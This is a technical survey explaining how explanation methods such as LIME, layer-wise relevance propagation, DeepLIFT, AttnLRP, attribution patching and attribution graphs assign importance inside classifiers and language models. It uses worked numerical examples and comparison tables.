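For the Adult RBF SVM, the average distance between LIME's grades and global AFI's was only 0.01 over 200 inputs. Grades are whole numbers, so any disagreement about an input gives a distance of at least 1. LIME and global AFI therefore disagreed on three inputs at most. Since global AFI gives every input the same grades, LIME must have given nearly every input the same grades too, even though it is supposed to explain individual predictions.

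LIME's default settings suggest a reason. According to the documentation for LIME, its samples for tabular data are spread around the mean of the dataset, not around the input. It also divides each numerical feature into quarters by default, and the width of its weighting function is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the weight of a sample as

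$$\exp\left(-\frac{m}{2 \times (0.75\sqrt{d})^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of features for which the sample and the input fall in different quarters. A sample that differs in every feature still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for one that matches in all of them. A random sample differs in about three quarters of the features, which gives a weight of 0.51. With many features, nearly all samples have a weight close to this, so the weighting does little to make the explanation local. What remains local is the division into quarters. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation depends on the input only through the quarters its values fall in.

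Laugel, Renard and colleagues found direct evidence of the same problem in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018). They tested how well LIME's linear model reproduced a classifier's labels close to the input, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a credit dataset, LIME scored 0.67 with its default width and 0.70 with a narrower one. Fitting the linear model to samples around the nearest part of the decision boundary raised the score to 0.85. The narrower width helped more on a simple two-feature dataset, where the score rose from 0.89 to 0.96.

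Making the width very small doesn't work either. When Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) reduced it to 0.1 for a wine classifier in *S-LIME*, every coefficient became zero. LIME draws its samples before weighting them, so almost all the weight fell on the input itself, leaving nothing to fit a slope to. S-LIME instead draws its samples close to the input. As the width shrinks, its coefficients approach the slopes of the model's output, as long as the output is smooth.

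The table is weaker evidence about LIME's width than it seems. For a linear SVM, local AFI should give the same grades at every width, because grades don't depend on scale. Yet the distance for the linear Adult SVM falls from 2.42 to 1.39 as the boxes grow. This is probably because the boxes stop at the edge of the input space, which narrows some ranges more than others. The same effect could explain part of the trend for the RBF SVMs. The large distances for polynomial SVMs may come from AFI's own approximation errors.

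The distances also don't show which measure is more accurate. Pal and colleagues had no common ground truth for local importance because the two methods use different neighbourhoods. LIME draws samples from a normal distribution and gives more weight to closer ones, while AFI treats every point in a box equally.

Gaudel and colleagues let the user choose S-LIME's sampling distribution, which allows a fairer comparison with AFI. S-LIME could sample uniformly from the box used for AFI and explain the SVM's score instead of a probability. For a degree-2 kernel, the best linear fit over a box has the same slopes as the score at the box's centre, so with enough samples, S-LIME's coefficients times the box's half-widths would match AFI. For other kernels, any remaining difference would come from SAVer's approximations.

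## How is a neural network's score passed back to its inputs?

LIME has to run a classifier on many altered inputs to explain one prediction. Explaining a neural network's prediction can take less computation, because calculating the score already gives each neuron's contribution to the next layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses these contributions to divide the score among the inputs. LRP splits the score among the neurons in the layer below the output, splits each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below that, and continues until it reaches the input features. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

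Let $z_{ij} = W_{ji}x_i$ be the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and let $z_j$ be the sum of these contributions plus the neuron's constant, or bias. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule passes this much of it to input $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

An input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. Without biases, the relevances in every layer add up to the score, which is the conservation property:

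$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = s(x)$$

The two-neuron network used earlier to compare Garson's and Olden's formulas has the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (2, 1) the hidden neurons have the values 3 and 1, so the score is 2. The basic rule works as follows:

1. The hidden neurons contribute 3 and −1 to the score, so their relevances are 3 and −1.
2. The first neuron's value of 3 consists of 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so its relevance splits into 2 and 1.
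3. The second neuron's value of 1 consists of 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and 1.
4. The totals are 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which add up to the score.

The gradient at this input is (0, 2), and multiplying each entry by the input's value also gives 0 and 2. In a ReLU network, the basic rule always gives the same result as gradient × input, up to a scaling factor.

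### Other rules for splitting relevance

The basic rule can produce very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, they get 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

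Some relevance then disappears at every step. The alpha-beta rule avoids this loss by splitting the positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions and $z_j^-$ the sum of the negative ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance. The three rules give quite different results for the same input, (2, 1):

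| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.30 | 1.22 | 1.52 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

A small change in $x_1$ has no effect on the score, which fits the basic rule. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 2 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it from 2 to 0. None of the rules gives these decreases of 1 and 2, and no rule that conserves the score could, because they add up to 3 and the score is 2.

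The basic rule also assigns relevance to biases. For the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), it gives each input a relevance of 1 and the bias −1, which add up to the score of 1. Bach and colleagues suggest dividing the bias's relevance among the inputs if necessary, which here leaves each input with 0.5.

Bach and colleagues applied LRP to image classifiers, where the relevances form a heatmap over the pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count in favour of the label "aeroplane", while the planes' tails consistently counted against it.

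Some of these image classifiers were SVMs. One of their kernels adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, $k(x, z) = \sum_j \min(x_j, z_j)$, so the score splits exactly into one part per feature. An RBF kernel doesn't allow an exact split. Bach and colleagues instead take a point $x_0$ on the decision boundary, where the score is zero, and multiply the slope of the score there by the feature's distance from $x_0$:

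$$R_j = \frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j}(x_0)\,(z_j - x_{0j})$$

In a small region, AFI is also close to a slope times a distance, but the distance is half the width of the feature's range. AFI therefore measures how far the feature could move the score, while relevance measures how far the feature has moved the score from zero.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation doesn't determine which rule to use. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that giving every pixel an equal share of the score would satisfy conservation, as would giving the whole score to the first pixel. They tried to derive better rules from Taylor's theorem, which gives a linear approximation of a function near a point. The formula for the RBF kernel above is an example, and $x_0$ is its root point.

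The result depends heavily on the root point. For the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), both slopes are 1 wherever the ReLU is active, and every point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is a possible root. The nearest is (0.5, 0.5), which gives each input a relevance of 0.5. The root (0, 1) gives all the relevance to $x_1$, and (1, 0) gives it all to $x_2$.

For a whole network, finding a good root point can be slow or impossible. The nearest one may also look the same as the original image, so the difference between them explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore uses a separate approximation for each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below, chooses a root point for that function, and passes the linear terms down. Montavon and colleagues found that this produces rules much like the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, and sets particular values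 for parameters that researchers had previously chosen by trial and error.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory doesn't justify the rules. If each layer's root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to a form of gradient × input. If the root point moves with the input, the next layer's calculation depends on its rate of movement. The theory doesn't specify that rate, so it can be chosen to produce any explanation.

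Their other main objection is that the root points may not be in the same linear region as the input. A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no ReLU switches on or off, and its gradient may be completely different in the next region, so Taylor's theorem requires both points to be in the same one. The usual rules don't guarantee this, and Sixt and Landgraf found many roots outside the input's region in a small test network. Deep networks can have an enormous number of regions, so each may be tiny.

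These objections undermine the derivation, but a rule without a good derivation might still give useful results, so its relevances need testing against the network's behaviour. Some rules also do badly on these tests, producing nearly the same heatmap after the later layers' weights are randomised.

### DeepLIFT

Both gradients and the basic LRP rule can miss inputs that clearly matter. Consider the score

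$$s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1). The ReLU receives −1 and is off, so the score is 1 and its gradient is zero. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change the score, because the other is enough to keep the ReLU off. LRP assigns all the relevance to the output's bias. Yet the score would be 0 if both inputs were 0. This is saturation: the inputs have already had their full effect, so a small change in them does nothing.

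DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares the input with a reference input and divides the difference between their scores. With (0, 0) as the reference, the calculation is:

1. The value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1. Each input accounts for −1 of this change of −2.
2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. This is half the change in its input, so each feature's contribution is halved to −0.5.
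3. The score subtracts the ReLU's output, so the contributions become 0.5 and 0.5.

They add up to 1, the difference between the two scores. Step 2 uses what Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale rule, which replaces the ReLU's slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. This ratio can be nonzero even when the slope is zero.

The same ratio removes sudden jumps in an input's contribution. For the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, gradient × input is zero while $x$ is below 10 and jumps to about 10 just above it. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's contribution rises continuously from zero once $x$ passes 10.

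The Rescale rule still fails when inputs have opposite effects on the value entering a ReLU. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the score is 2, and the Rescale rule assigns all of it to $x_2$, even though setting $x_1$ to zero would also reduce the score to zero.

A second rule, RevealCancel, calculates the effects of the positive and negative changes separately. The ReLU receives 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$. Adding the 3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it after the −2 raises it by 1, so the positive part gets the average, 2. Adding the −2 first changes the output by 0, and adding it after the 3 changes it by −2, so the negative part gets −1. Subtracting these from the inputs' direct contributions, 3 and 0, gives $3 - 2 = 1$ for $x_1$ and $0 - (-1) = 1$ for $x_2$. RevealCancel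 averages over orders as SHAP does, but only for two groups at a single neuron.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested these rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels to turn one digit into another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the scores more than erasing those chosen with the other methods. They also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, where one label required two short patterns to appear together. Gradient × input and the Rescale rule sometimes gave no positive importance to one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the later layers corrected this. But RevealCancel can assign importance to weak signals that a neuron's threshold is meant to filter out, so the best results on DNA came from using the Rescale rule in the earlier layers.

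### Choosing a reference

DeepLIFT's contributions depend on the reference as much as on the input. For the saturated score above, still at (1, 1), three references give three answers:

| Reference | Score at the reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing the reference by asking what the input should be compared with. They used a blank image for digits. For DNA, they either used the average frequency of each letter or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence.

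DeepLIFT always gives zero importance to a feature that has the same value in the input and the reference. With a blank reference, it can't give any importance to the blank space above a digit 1, even though that space helps to distinguish the 1 from a 7. Gradient × input and the basic LRP rule have the same problem with any feature whose value is zero, so their results depend on how the data are encoded. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1 so that both could count as evidence.

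### Importance of hidden neurons

The backward pass can also stop at a hidden layer, which shows which neurons the network used for a prediction. The simplest measure of this kind, internal influence, is the average slope of the score with respect to a neuron $y$ over a chosen distribution of inputs $P$:

$$I_y = \int \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}(x)\,P(x)\,dx$$

Internal influence does not account for how much a neuron's value changes. Suppose the score is $10h_1 + h_2$, with $h_1 = 0.01x$ and $h_2 = x$. Internal influence is 10 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. But when $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the first neuron adds only 0.1 to the score and the second adds 1.

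Conductance corrects this. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the change in each feature. (In the saturation example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5, as with DeepLIFT.) The conductance of a neuron counts only the part of this effect that passes through it:

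$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the position along the line. The two neurons now get 0.1 and 1. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the score.

The formula requires a separate derivative of the neuron for every input feature, which made the original software slow. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) use the chain rule to combine these derivatives into one, the rate at which the neuron changes along the line:

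$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

This version, called neuron integrated gradients, has the same value as conductance. A program can approximate it by taking small steps, multiplying the slope at each step by the change in the neuron's activation, and adding up the products.

They then compared it with DeepLIFT on a digit classifier. For each image, they reset the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from their reference values and checked how well the neurons' importances predicted the change in the score.

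| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 |
| Slope × difference from reference | 457 | 255 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422 | 146 | 15 |

Averaging slopes along the line worked no better than using a single slope in this test, perhaps because saturation is rare in this network. Only RevealCancel made a clear difference. More efficient code would narrow the gap in running time. Shrikumar and colleagues still see a reason to prefer neuron integrated gradients in some cases, because DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

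### Why transformers need new rules

The basic LRP rule assumes that a neuron adds up separate contributions from its inputs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain steps that don't work this way. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a list of numbers, or vector. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. They compute three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The output $O$ is then

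$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The products in $Z$ measure how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns a token's matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted sum of the values.

Three kinds of step cause trouble:

- **Products of activations.** In $AV$, both factors depend on the input. Gradient × input credits each factor with the whole product, so the total doubles.
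- **Softmax.** Each weight depends on all the matches. When every match is zero, softmax still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, which no input accounts for.
- **Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly divide a vector by a measure of its overall size, such as its standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient × input gives relevances that add up to almost zero.

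*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. The remaining calculation is linear in the values, so the older rules work again. But the queries and keys get no relevance, even though they determine which tokens the network uses.

### AttnLRP

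Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also pass relevance through the attention weights. A product's relevance is divided equally between its two factors. For normalisation, AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged, as CP-LRP does. For softmax, it uses gradient × input within that step:

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

In an example with two tokens, the matches are 1.10 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are 4 and 0, the output is 3. CP-LRP assigns the full 3 to the first token's value, while AttnLRP assigns 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the token's weight. The softmax rule then passes $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.5) = 0.41$ to the first match and nothing to the second.

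The other 1.09 is not passed back. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all the matches are zero, so it acts as if it had a bias.

The AttnLRP paper tests its method by removing tokens or image patches from the input, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the relevance measure is good, the network's score falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two score curves, so higher is better.

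| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

AttnLRP's large gain on images comes mostly from the gamma rule, not from how it handles attention. AttnLRP used this rule for the vision transformer to reduce noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. CP-LRP with the gamma rule scored 6.06, almost the same as AttnLRP.

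The attention rules seem to matter more in networks with many products and softmaxes. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the token with the highest relevance score was part of the correct answer in a question-answering test. For Mixtral, a language model that uses softmax to choose between groups of neurons, this happened 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the rates were 94% and 91%.

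### Conflicting results

Other tests give less clear results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The subject determines the right form, so a good measure should rank it highly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens when the model chose correctly.

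| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit, like CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, and it doesn't trace relevance back through the layers between attention steps. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, including on larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models consist of similar parts. The test also assumes that a model that chooses the right verb does so because of the subject, but the model may sometimes use other clues.

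*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevances with the change in score when a single token is removed. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which ignores the attention weights. The paper attributes the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current matches. That slope can be a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as removing a token. Switching from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's helped most in the middle and later layers.

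On longer reviews the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and CP-LRP on the long reviews. Removing one token at a time is also an imperfect standard. In the saturation example, it gives both inputs zero importance because each makes up for the other's absence.

### Later versions

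Several later methods change AttnLRP's rules or make them easier to apply. Arras and colleagues show that software can compute AttnLRP as gradient × input after a few changes to the network's code. For example, to split a product's score equally between its factors, the program treats half of the product as a constant when computing gradients. This halves each factor's gradient without changing the network's output. The modified code ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

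*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a method that doesn't need separate code for each architecture. It follows the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, and applies a rule to each basic operation.

A transformer receives each token's position as well as the token itself, so part of the score may depend on word order. Earlier methods trace relevance only to the words and lose this part, which violates conservation. *Revisiting LRP* identifies this omission and assigns relevance to positions as well.

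*HiLRP* (2026) covers many variants of attention used in image models by breaking them into four kinds of operation: weighted sums, products of activations, normalisations and rearrangements. It divides a product's relevance equally between its factors, as AttnLRP does, but groups softmax with the normalisations and treats its denominator as a constant. Each weight then depends on a single match, so relevance can pass through softmax without loss, which satisfies conservation. In the two-token example, the first match would get the full 1.5 instead of 0.41. However, treating the denominator as a constant ignores the fact that a better match for one token lowers the weights of the others.

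*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies such rules while a model that handles text and images generates its answer. It too passes relevance through normalisation unchanged, on the assumption that normalising changes only the scale of the activations.

AttnLRP assigns relevance to every hidden neuron, so researchers can also test it by changing those neurons. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 an unfinished sentence about where ice bears live, and the model completed it with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was active mainly on text about cold places. After they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The amplified neuron could have caused much of this change by itself, so the result is better evidence of what that neuron does than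 of how much the cold-places neuron mattered.

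## How is influence traced inside language models, and what is left unexplained?

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. For any text, it computes one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. After "City: Barcelona, Country:", the top token should be "Spain". LRP can divide that score among the words of the text. Researchers who want to know how the model arrives at "Spain" also measure the importance of its internal components, such as neurons or attention heads. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values.)

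### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's importance by replacing its value with one from another prompt:

1. Run the model on two prompts, such as the one about Barcelona and the same text with "Beijing", and store the internal values.
2. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one component's value with its value from the second prompt.
3. Record the change in the score.

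If $x$ is the first prompt, and $a$ and $a'$ are the component's values on the two prompts, its effect is

$$\Delta = s(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - s(x)$$

The score $s$ is often the difference between two tokens' scores, here "Spain" and "China". A component's measured effect depends on the choice of the second prompt. Here both prompts ask for a country, so a component that only detects this request has the same value in both and gets an effect of zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

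Activation patching is exact, but it needs a separate run for every component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each component's value by the slope of the score at the first prompt:

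$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}(x)$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested the same calculation on a digit classifier, where it did as well as averaging slopes along a path. It can fail badly in language models, partly because of softmax.

### A saturated softmax

Suppose an attention head weighs two tokens, whose matches with the query are 6 and 0. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If that token's value would add 10 to the score at full weight and the other's would add nothing, the score is 9.98.

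Patching in the first token's key from another prompt lowers that token's match from 6 to 0. The weight falls to 0.5 and the score to 5, so the true effect is −4.98. Softmax is almost flat at a match of 6, where the slope of the score is 0.025. Attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of $-6 \times 0.025 = -0.15$, about 34 times too small.

Swapping the two prompts causes the opposite error, an overestimate. At a match of 0 the slope is 2.5, so the estimated effect of raising the match to 6 is 15, about three times the true effect of 4.98. Overestimates do less harm in practice, because researchers usually check the highest-ranked components with activation patching but are unlikely to check a component with an estimate near zero.

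### Better estimates

Kramár and colleagues correct this error by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using slopes only for the rest of the network. In the example, the attention weight changes by −0.498, and multiplying that by the slope of 10 gives the correct −4.98.

They also address cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −5, the estimated total is zero. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the slopes through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 5, so the component's estimate is no longer zero.

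Kramár and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to find the most important components, rather than the correlation with activation patching. On Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives they tried, and their corrections to it usually reduced the count further. They also patched random subsets of the lower-ranked components to put a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking missed.

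Another approach averages the slope along a path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) adapts integrated gradients by moving the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) in a straight line from one prompt to the other. In the softmax example, moving only the match from 6 to 0 is enough. Averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal steps gives −4.98.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the curvature of the score instead. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, their estimate is

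$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

This takes one extra backward pass. When the change is large, they split it into several steps and apply the formula at each. In the softmax example, one correction gives only −0.59, while five steps give −4.88.

They also treat a large correction, relative to the original estimate, as a warning sign. In the example, the correction is about 3 times the original estimate, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

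Zhang and Wang compared several methods with activation patching. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must complete sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the facts task tests its factual knowledge.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
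|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama. On Pythia, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change was too large for one step. The results for facts are puzzling because both multi-step methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma their estimates agree and are both off by about 41%. This suggests that something other than too few steps causes the remaining error.

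Even moderate errors can hide an important component. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

An option that needs less computation is to learn the errors from a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that most errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to patch the components with the largest estimates. A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts, and corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on a facts task by 75% to 79%.

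### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the slope in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. It takes no more passes through the network than attribution patching. The paper compares both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. Each cell shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

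| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The MLP layers are the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream.

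The largest gains are for MLP outputs, and the correlations for Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, remain modest. In the softmax example, relevance patching would still estimate −0.15, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used special rules for normalisation and activation functions but none for attention.

These correlations may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. The correlation was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero.

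### Attribution graphs

Patching gives each component an importance but doesn't show how components influence one another. Single neurons are also hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, address both problems with attribution graphs. The graphs use learned units that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "Michael Jordan" or "a number ending in 6". (The paper calls these units features, but they are internal to the model, unlike input features.)

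The procedure is:

1. **Train a replacement for the MLP layers.** A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers from units of which only a few are active at once. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
2. **Match the original model on one prompt.** At each layer and token, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt.
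3. **Trace the direct effects.** The only nonlinear steps left are the units' own activation functions, so the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier units and the added differences.
4. **Remove the minor parts.** The full graph can have millions of connections. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically cuts their number to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

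The contribution of unit $s$ to a later unit $t$ is its activation times a weight, and the contributions add up to the later unit's input:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes between the two units, including those through attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One set of paths determines the last digit from units for numbers ending in 6 and 9, while other paths estimate the size of the sum. Together they produce 95. To test this, they suppressed the units for the final 6 in the original model, and its answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the units for the final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the account is incomplete.

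### Error nodes

Without the added differences from step 2, the replacement model can behave differently from the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts where the original was at least 80% confident. Adding the differences makes the match exact but doesn't explain why they arise. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which contributes to later units but has no inputs of its own.

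Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that strongly influence the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. Both scores use the absolute values of contributions.

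Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one unit and 10% from an error node, and that unit gets 70% of its input from tokens and 30% from another error node. Completeness is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.7, or about 0.8. The replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, because it counts only paths with no error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues report similar figures for one example graph, with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When they gave each layer its own transcoder, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Graphs built from per-layer transcoders have longer paths, with more chances for an error to break them.

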